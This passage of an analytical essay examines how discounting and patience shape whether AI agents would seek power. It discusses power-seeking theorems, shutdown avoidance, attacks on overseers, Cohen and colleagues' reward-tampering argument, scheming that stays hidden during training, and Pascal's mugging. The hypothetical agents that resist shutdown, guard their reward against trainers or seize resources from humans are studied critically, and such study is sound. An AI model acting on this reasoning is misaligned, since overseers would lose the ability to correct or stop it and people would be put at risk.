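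Blackwell optimality is a stricter version of the same limit. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Temporary losses still count under this test because all of those discount factors give them some weight. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that any finite decision problem of the kind used in reinforcement learning has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. Raising the discount factor further above this threshold does not change which policies are optimal.

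Suppose the agent faces the threat with a 1 per cent chance of arriving in period 1,000, and must either attack now, at a cost of 50 periods of income, or never. It will attack only if its discount factor is above about 0.9998, an effective horizon of roughly 5,900 periods. If the threat were due immediately, the agent would need a horizon of 5,000 periods. The delay has little effect on the decision once the horizon is several times longer than the delay.

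Below the threshold, an agent's choice can change more than once as it becomes more patient. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can take a reward of 10 at once or choose a path that brings nothing at first, then a gain of 50, then a loss of 50. With a discount factor of γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If the gain were the spoils of an attack and the loss were retaliation, the agent would attack only if it were moderately patient.

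### Hyperbolic discounting and broken plans

Fedus and colleagues cite evidence that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, which means they give a reward D periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kD). With k = 0.01, the weight falls by about 1 per cent over the first period, as it does for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99. But at 1,000 periods, the hyperbolic weight is 0.09, about 2,100 times the exponential weight.

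Hyperbolic weights decline so slowly that their sum is infinite. With an endless steady income, an agent using them would give up any finite amount of income to remove any chance of permanent ruin. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) suggests avoiding this by raising the denominator to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2 and k is still 0.01, removing the 1 per cent threat due in period 1,000 is worth about 0.09 periods of income. That is still about 2,100 times its value to the agent with γ = 0.99.

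Whether the agent would attack is less clear, because hyperbolic discounters change their minds. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days but, a month later, choose 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. They are willing to wait an extra day only while that day is far off. Similarly, an agent may sincerely plan to take on the burden of an attack later, then want to postpone it again when the time comes.

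Suppose an attack costs 100 units now and 0.5 per cent more with each period of delay, because the rival is arming. Unless stopped, the rival will inflict a loss of 5,000 units in period 1,000. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 would prefer to attack in about 100 periods. The attack will cost 165 units by then, but discounting halves this to about 82. When period 100 arrives, the cost is no longer discounted, and the agent would rather wait another 100 periods.

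A sophisticated agent, unlike a naive one, foresees these changes of mind and plans around them. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who can either endure the hardship of quitting at some point or die painfully at a known date. The best time to quit keeps changing as time passes, so a sophisticated smoker looks for a plan that none of her future selves would want to abandon.

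Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time as a separate player in a game and, when the game is finite, solve it by working backwards from the end. In the example of the arming rival, the last period in which the agent would rather attack than accept the loss is period 391, when attacking means giving up about 703 units. In period 138, it would rather give up 199 units at once than leave the attack until period 391. Before period 138, it can wait because it knows it will attack then.

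| Agent | Plan at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | Never attack | Never attacks |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | Attack immediately | Attacks immediately, for 100 units |
| Hyperbolic, naive | Attack in about 100 periods | Keeps postponing, then drops the plan around period 450 |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | Attack in period 138 | Attacks in period 138, for 199 units |

For hundreds of periods, the naive agent intends to attack, but it never does. It would attack if it could commit itself in advance, for instance by building a weapon that fired automatically in period 100.

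A moving window can produce the same behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always cares only about the next two steps. It can stop for a reward of 1/2 in the first step, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, so it never stops and earns nothing. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games have rewards arranged like this.

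### When plans hold

Lattimore and Hutter prove an exact condition for an agent to keep its plans in every environment. Write d_t^k for the weight that the agent, at time k, gives to a reward at time t. Its plans hold if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for every t from k onwards.

The agent can rescale all its remaining weights by the same amount without changing its ranking of policies, but it must keep their proportions the same. A fixed end date meets this condition, unlike a moving window. If weights depend only on the length of the delay, exponential discounting is the only form that meets it, as Robert Strotz first proved in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter show that the total change in the agent's weights over time limits its loss, judged by its original weights, so small violations such as rounding errors in a discount factor cannot cause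 large reversals.

Weights tied to calendar dates can take almost any shape. An agent that gives period t a weight of 1/t², always counting from the same starting date, will keep its plans but become more patient with age. At time t, about half its remaining weight falls within the next t periods, so its horizon doubles each time its age doubles. The agent may correctly judge that attacking a threat 1,000 periods away isn't worth the resources, but the same attack may be worthwhile when the agent is older and faces a similar threat equally far off. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that the effective horizon stays bounded if the weights fall faster than a geometric sequence, which rules out this kind of growth.

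### Hyperbolic weights from an uncertain hazard

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting can arise from uncertainty about danger. Fedus and colleagues set out the derivation. If an agent faces a known hazard rate λ, its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. If it does not know λ, it must average this chance over the possible values. When its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

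∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running over all hazard rates from zero upwards.

As with an uncertain background hazard, the possibility that the danger is low contributes most of the average weight given to distant rewards. Suppose the mean hazard is 1 per cent per period. The weight of a reward 1,000 periods away is 0.00005 if the agent knows the hazard exactly, 0.05 if it considers every rate from 0 to 2 per cent equally likely, and 0.09 if its beliefs follow the exponential distribution. An agent that is unsure how dangerous the world is can therefore care a thousand times more about a distant threat than one that is certain of the mean hazard.

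Sozou's derivation does not by itself explain why an agent would abandon its plans. An agent that survives to time s has evidence about the hazard. If it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, its weight for a later time t becomes (1 + ks)/(1 + kt). This is a constant multiple of the original weight, 1/(1 + kt), so it satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The agent abandons its plans if it ignores this evidence and starts every period from its original beliefs.

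An agent that does learn becomes more patient. With k = 0.01, 900 safe periods reduce its estimate of the hazard from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so it expects a longer future to protect from any other threat. If the uncertain hazard came from the rival, those 900 periods would also be evidence that the rival was less dangerous than the agent had feared.

The effect of changing the form of discounting can also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes an agent choosing one of six targets with different delays and payoffs. Replacing exponential discounting at γ = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting at k = 1 leads a risk-neutral agent to choose a nearer target with a risky payoff, and each of two risk-averse agents to choose a more distant target with a safer payoff. The hyperbolic agents here are more impatient at first and more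 patient later than the exponential ones.

### When stakes grow over time

Discounting reduces the weight of a later loss, but that loss may be larger. If an agent expanded through space at a constant speed, the volume within its reach would grow with the cube of time. If its income grew in proportion to that volume, the discounted value of its income in period t would be proportional to t³γ^t. This value peaks at t = 3/ln(1/γ), which is near period 298 when γ is 0.99.

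For this agent, losing the income of period 1,000 would matter about 48 times as much as losing that of period 10. If its income were constant, the later loss would matter about one twenty-thousandth as much as the earlier one. About 1 per cent of the value of the agent's whole future would lie beyond period 1,000, compared with 0.004 per cent if its income were constant. Exponential discounting eventually outweighs the growth in income, and by period 3,000 a period's income has negligible weight.

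Compound growth has a stronger effect. If income grows by a fraction g each period, the agent behaves as if its income were constant and its discount factor were γ(1 + g). Growth of 0.9 per cent per period raises an effective horizon of 100 periods to about 917, and raises the weight of a threat due in period 1,000 from 0.00004 to about 0.34. Growth of slightly more than 1 per cent cancels the discounting, so no threat of permanent ruin is too distant to matter. A low γ is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ignore remote threats, unless its stakes also stay roughly constant.

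### Why a training discount is not a time preference

Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning usually choose a discount factor, γ, often for reasons unrelated to how much anyone values the future. Moghimi and colleagues explain that values of γ near 1 make learning slow and unstable because the estimates of future reward vary more. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that lowering γ generally gives much more stable results in systems built on neural networks, even when the real objective has no discounting. *AdaGamma* (2026) also says that γ strongly affects variance and how training behaves, among other things.

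A low discount factor (γ) can also compensate for scarce data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning methods, reducing γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, which penalises a system for fitting chance patterns in its training data. However, *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) argues that artificially lowering γ is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare, because the system must connect its actions to results many steps later.

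Developers' programs may not apply the discount consistently. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche et al., 2020) examines systems in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. Practitioners usually discount rewards in the critic but leave out the corresponding factor when they update the actor. The paper proposes that such a system may be optimizing an undiscounted objective, and that the critic's discount factor, γ, trades accuracy against variance.

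The discount factor γ also depends on the length of a step. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes controllers for a rocket engine, some with a reward window of 10 time units, which the researchers chose because it improved training. They calculated γ from the interval between actions, so with the same window, acting ten times per time unit instead of once would raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99.

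For a language model, a step may be a single token (a word or part of a word). Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward for a correct answer for each token of reasoning the model writes first. This substantially shortens its reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing its accuracy. The model learns to be brief, but this doesn't show whether it would prefer a benefit this year to one next year.

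Some researchers object to the discount factor altogether. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) calls it arbitrary, with little meaning in engineering, and identifies conditions under which it keeps an agent from reaching its goal. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that in tasks without an end, discounting does not define an optimal policy for systems that approximate values, as neural networks do, and recommends average reward instead. A system that came to value average reward for its own sake would accept any one-time loss to avoid permanent ruin, but a system trained on average reward need not adopt it as a goal.

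Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that training with a discount factor (γ) of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. They trained simple learners this way on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting brings more reward now, while cooperating brings more in the next round. A learner that maximises only immediate reward should always defect, yet some learned to cooperate. This happened often under population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. This outer process compares results over many rounds, so it can favour learners whose actions increase later reward. Q-learning, a common method without an outer process, also sometimes produced cooperation. Even the learners that cooperated may have no preferences about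 the future, because they are so simple.

Training also divides experience into episodes, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the length of an episode limits what training can directly reward or punish. If episodes last a month, no reward can depend on what happens in a trillion years. Training would penalise a system that sacrificed reward within the month for the sake of the distant future. But it would not penalise a concern for the distant future that never affected the system's behaviour during training, or one that led it to seek reward to preserve its goals.

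Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make such concerns somewhat more likely, since they give a system more practice reasoning about distant consequences, but he describes part of this intuition as hazy. Developers may also deliberately give a system long-term goals. A company that wants a system to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year to judge each action, so it may reward actions that its staff expect to be profitable. If this works, the system will care about results far beyond any episode. It may instead learn to please the staff who assess it, and its horizon could then be as short as the time until their next assessment.

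## Do farsighted optimisers seek power in general?

Developers may not know what goals a trained system has acquired, but some researchers think they can still predict part of its behaviour. They argue that money, information and survival help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. If power over others helps in the same way, a farsighted agent could have a reason for precautionary aggression whatever it ultimately wanted.

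*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) presents the first formal theory of this tendency. Saklakov relies on its theorems to argue that almost any misaligned machine has an incentive to take control.

### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, as Saklakov does, but leave the rewards open. They fix the states and the possible moves, then ask which moves would be best under different assignments of reward to states. They measure the power a state offers by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

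POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining value into a weighted average per period, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent must either accept permanent shutdown or step into a hallway. From the hallway it can enter room A, B or C, where it stays for good. Each state, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Shutdown's reward is high if shutdown happens to serve the agent's goal. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one random draw. The power of the hallway is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

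An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future will head for the best of the four end states. Shutdown is the best under a quarter of reward functions, so the agent stays on under the other three quarters. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would stay on under 99 per cent of them.

Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that rewards are random. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and room A makes staying on best. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown is best in 6 of them, while staying on is best in 18. The general theorem says that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is the paper's definition of "most" reward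 functions.

The move that gives an agent more power is not always the best one. In another of the paper's examples, one move gives access to three end states and the other to two of those three. The first move offers more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is the best move for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

### What the discount factor changes

Some of the theorems hold at any discount factor. Suppose an agent must choose between two hallways, one leading to two rooms and the other to three. The larger branch contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including the time it takes to reach each room, so it is optimal for at least as many reward functions at every γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, with random rewards, the branches tie because the agent cares only about which hallway has the higher reward.

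In the shutdown case, the agent enters shutdown at once but has to cross the hallway to reach a room, so neither branch contains an exact copy of the other. For cases like this, Turner and colleagues' proof that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown covers only agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case of γ = 1. They also show that power changes continuously with γ, so a move that strictly increases power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether the move is also likely to be optimal at those values of γ. Thorstad (2026) overstates their result in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by presenting shutdown avoidance as following at every discount factor.

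At low discount factors, shutdown can be optimal more often than staying on. Suppose the rewards for the hallway, shutdown and the three rooms are 1, 1, 0, −10 and −100 in some order. At γ = 0.5, shutdown is optimal for 33 of the 60 possible orders and staying on for 27. At γ = 0.999, the counts are 24 and 36. An impatient agent may shut down rather than cross a very unpleasant hallway to reach a good room, even when a patient agent would cross it.

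Staying on is better when (1 − γ)h + γm exceeds the reward for shutdown, where h is the hallway's reward and m is the best room's. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 1/2 + γ/4. The table compares this chance with how much reward an agent should give up, on average, to be able to refuse shutdown, in units of the highest possible reward for one period.

| Discount factor γ | Share of reward functions that favour staying on | Average price worth paying to be able to refuse |
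|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 29 |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 299 |

Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, the share of reward functions that favour staying on hardly changes, but the amount an agent would give up to stay on rises about 120-fold. The theorems concern only the share. They help to explain why agents with very different goals might all prefer to keep running, but not how much harm an agent would do to keep running. That depends on how much it would give up, and therefore on how patient it is.

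### From avoiding shutdown to attacking overseers

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not prove this, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Their model has a single agent, so any overseers are part of its environment.

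An agent that avoids shutdown would attack whoever might shut it down only if several more conditions hold. It must be able to disable its overseers. Attacking them must protect it better than hiding, copying itself or remaining useful. Its goals must not depend on their help, and it must not care about them enough to hold back.

The example shows how much depends on these premises. Suppose that overseers who are left alone will shut the agent down with probability q, and that an attack on them fails with probability f, which also leads to shutdown. If γ is close to 1, the three quarters of reward functions that favour staying on all favour attacking when f is below q and leaving the overseers alone when f is above q. If room C is available only with the overseers' help and q is small, even an attack that cannot fail is best for only about half of reward functions.

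According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humans may close off options for an agent, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the gap between the theorems and the feared conclusion "premise shifting". Power could help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

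An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), deals more directly with harm to others. As Thorstad describes it, an agent divides the universe into regions, moves resources between them, and adds up the value of all regions over a fixed number of steps without discounting. It will strip a region it does not care about whenever it can use the resources elsewhere, and a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad replies that the first result is no surprise, since he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning, and that if designers gave the region where humans live a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. In any case, the agent in this model takes from regions because they are useful to it, whether or not anyone there is a threat, so the harm is not precautionary.

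### Whether the count describes real agents

A count of reward functions depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If the example had three rooms and ten dream states, a very patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland 10 times out of 13. If this prediction were good, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, the prediction is bad, and counting states was also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

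The second possibility seems more plausible. It weakens the count but leaves the simpler reason for avoiding shutdown, which is that an agent has to be running to do most tasks.

Thorstad also argues that the rearrangements are irrelevant to how an actual agent behaves. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, but this does not mean that the person nearly became a criminal. Upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training might do the same for machines. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that finding one without bad incentives may be hard.

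How hard it would be is an empirical question. Thorstad considers the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer is evidence that such systems understand what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what they would do during a long task. Thorstad's earlier paper distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

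The theorems also assume optimal policies, and no real system always finds the best move. Turner and colleagues discuss an agent with an astronomical number of actions, only one of which leads to each of two desirable end states. In theory, the branch containing those states offers more power, but an agent that cannot find the right actions would do better in the other branch. Similarly, a lottery player does not have the power to win just because some choice of numbers would win. Which positions an agent should seek therefore depends on its planning depth as well as its patience.

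In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory from optimal policies to "retargetable" decision-makers, which a change in parameters can redirect towards different outcomes. They speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced system, and that most settings would therefore produce policies that tend to seek power. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved.

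*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models goals that designers have misspecified, instead of arbitrary goals. The designers' true reward function is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises a proxy. The proxy reflects the designers' wishes but contains no further information about the environment the agent will act in. This is closer to how developers work than a random rearrangement of rewards, and it partly answers the complaint that power-seeking theorems ignore designers.

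### Power as a wider choice of outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. The agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximise expected utility over the final outcomes. There is no discount factor, so an outcome counts in full however many steps away it is. Tarsney assumes nothing about the agents' goals except that the agents are not indifferent between all outcomes, and that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they want.

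An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and others as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power lets the agent improve on the other position in every direction, as more money might, the agent is certain to choose the more powerful one. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

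Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with three of the four outcomes should choose the first position, which is certain to satisfy it, over the second, which would satisfy it with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

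The first kind of agent wants power mainly to prevent a disaster, so it has the more obvious motive for precautionary aggression. But because it is easy to satisfy, it may gain little from controlling anything else.

The ranking problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Tarsney expects this to tempt most agents unless they already have good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. Suppose four outcomes are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to an agent, and a failed attempt would leave it with the worst. If it would face equal chances of all four without trying, it should try for absolute power when its chance of success is above a half. If it would be sure of the second-best outcome without trying, it needs a chance above two thirds. In a world with many strong parties, where nobody can hope for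 such control, Tarsney thinks the convergence results may predict relatively little.

One agent's power does not always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would go along with anything the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves to later work the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent aim. Agents might also be averse to seeking power, which would make their behaviour even less predictable.

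### An agent that guards its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, do not rely on a count of possible goals. They argue that a particular kind of learner would come to want control of its own reward signal. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows this number to an agent, which receives it as a reward. The argument then goes through these steps:

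1. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.
2. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward matches the number on the box, or it matches the number the camera sees. Without strong innate convictions about such details, the agent should consider both plausible.
3. A rational and sufficiently advanced agent will test them if it can do so without risking much reward. It might put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the paper, which rules out the box.
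4. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.
5. It can always use more energy to reduce the risk that something will damage the camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person.
6. If it can gain enough power and beat humans in direct competition, it will take the energy that they need to survive.

The agent needs some concern for the future by the third step, because an experiment takes effort now and brings its benefit later. By the fifth step, it needs a long horizon. According to The Conversation, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 "forevermore", so a small risk in each period threatens an enormous total reward. Capping the reward at 1 does not help, since the agent can still make that reward more secure. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a very myopic learner as one that chooses each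 action to maximise the very next reward. Such a learner would gain nothing by protecting the camera from next year's asteroid.

Between these extremes, how much the agent will risk depends on its patience. Even a fairly impatient agent has reason to take energy that is free and unguarded, because it has no other use for its efforts. Whether it should fight people for energy depends on how patient it is and how likely the attack is to fail. Suppose that people have a 0.001 per cent chance per period of ruining the camera for good, that the agent faces no other danger, and that it would lose all future reward if an attack failed. The formula for attacks that may fail then implies that it should accept less than a 0.01 per cent chance of failure at γ = 0.9, about 1 per cent at γ = 0.999 and about 9 per cent at γ = 0.9999. Other dangers to the camera would lower these figures, but the agent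 could work to remove those too, and removing each one would make the next more worth removing.

The second and fourth steps are the most open to dispute. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself is what matters, but this does not show that a learner must adopt that idea. A system that has already learned a lot about people might start out firmly convinced that the number on the box is what matters. Hear This Idea also raises the objection that systems trained with rewards do not automatically want reward. A person may refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful because taking it would change what they care about.

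One answer is that an agent might pursue reward without valuing it for its own sake, and the later steps of the argument would still apply to it. For example, an agent that wanted to protect its present goals might try to control the process that assigns its rewards, since further training could change those goals. It would then have a motive to guard against its trainers.

The last two steps also need more support. Seizing energy would provoke resistance, so it could, at least temporarily, put the camera in more danger than it removed. Cohen and Hutter assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would win such a contest. They suggest that governments might ban agents of this kind, which a later section discusses. Without the assumption that the agent would win, it might do better to keep its operators content, since they already have their own reasons to maintain the camera.

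## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

For an agent that maximises expected utility, a large enough loss can offset any fall in probability. The agent with the one-in-a-million neighbour would spend only a limited amount on safety, because the neighbour could take no more than the agent's future income. There may be no such limit for an agent that cares about a quantity that could always be larger, such as the number of people who live or die.

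The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3^27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but it is hard to justify a probability low enough to offset a number of that size. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its prior probability. A very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

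In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal values the 10 livres inside at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal has already admitted that he values happy days without limit, is not averse to risk and does not discount the future, so he hands over the wallet.

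### A one-in-a-trillion enemy

Suppose a rival has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying a future that would otherwise contain 10^30 good lives. The expected loss is 10^18 lives, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. An agent that counts all these lives equally should accept an attack on the rival that kills a billion people, as long as the survivors can still build that future. Even if the attack had a one-in-a-million chance of working, it would save a trillion lives in expectation.

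The agent would also neglect more likely dangers. A second rival with a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people means an expected loss of 100,000 lives. If the agent could stop only one rival, it should choose the first. It should save 1,000 people for certain instead of stopping the first rival only if that rival's chance of success fell below one in 10^27.

### One million paperclips

An agent with a modest goal can still have a drive to eliminate remote threats. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a machine whose final goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the machine can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, because its sensors could be faulty, it could have miscounted, or some of the paperclips could be defective. It therefore counts and inspects them again, and may turn more and more material into computers to search for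 mistakes it has overlooked.

A machine could have a utility of 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. If it is 99.9999 per cent sure after the first count, a second count that halves its doubt raises its expected utility by 0.0000005. That is reason enough to count again, because the machine would lose nothing else it values by counting. If the paperclips must also keep existing, the machine has a reason to guard them. It should disable a passer-by who has a one-in-a-trillion chance of melting one, as long as the attack puts the paperclips at less risk than that.

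A mugger could not tempt this machine with an enormous reward, because its utility can never exceed 1. The stakes in the mugging are large enough to outweigh every other concern, but the paperclip machine has no other concerns. It would help to give it some. If each hour of activity reduced its utility by a billionth of a unit, it would stop once it expected another hour of checking to add less than that. Bostrom also considers a machine that needs to be only 95 per cent sure of success. This machine might still seize vast resources, because doing so would meet the standard just as a modest plan would.

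### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous stakes does not depend on expected utility theory. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by 10 and cuts its probability by only 0.1 per cent. The person accepts 50,000 exchanges, is left with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

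The same argument works for losses, and so for threats:

1. Start with one year of suffering for certain. This could be the price of an attack.
2. Compare it with a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 years of suffering, which seems worse.
3. Continue in the same way. After about 27,600 steps, the probability is one in a trillion and the suffering would last about 10^27,600 years.
4. If each prospect is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, the last prospect is worse than the first. The agent should therefore accept the certain year of suffering to avoid it.

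Anyone who accepts the conclusion is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. For gains, this means that for any sure payoff x and any positive probability p, some finite payoff y makes a chance p of y better than x for certain. This is nearly the same as fanaticism. Anyone who rejects a step is timid, meaning that at some point a slight change in probability matters more than any change in the size of the payoff. Anyone who accepts every step but rejects the conclusion has to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Whether such an agent attacks could depend on the order in which it considers its options.

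Recklessness implies that some loss would be large enough to justify attacking even an improbable enemy. Real rivals may be unable to cause a loss that large, so a reckless agent need not attack every improbable enemy.

The most serious problem for reckless agents comes from threats with no upper limit. Suppose a rival will cause a loss of 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. This is the St Petersburg gamble with losses instead of winnings. Each possible loss adds 1 unit to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. An agent with unbounded utility should accept a certain loss of a million units to eliminate the rival, although the rival has only about a one in 500,000 chance of causing a larger loss. The same holds for any other loss the rival might cause. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories lead to gambles of this kind.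 They also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

Timid agents have a different problem if utility has a floor, because an agent near the floor has little more to lose and will take desperate risks. Suppose that losing a billion lives is already almost as bad as possible. An agent facing that loss for certain should then prefer a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of losing 10^30 lives and a 1 per cent chance of losing none. It might start a war it will almost certainly lose to avoid a limited defeat. Beckstead and Thomas find this appetite for risk especially implausible.

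### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making it possible for infinitely many blissful lives to exist in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Fanaticism also favours the research when the number of lives is finite but large enough.

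Many people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the appeal to intuition, but they are also a reason to doubt anyone who claims that a rival's chance of causing disaster is one in a trillion rather than one in a quadrillion.

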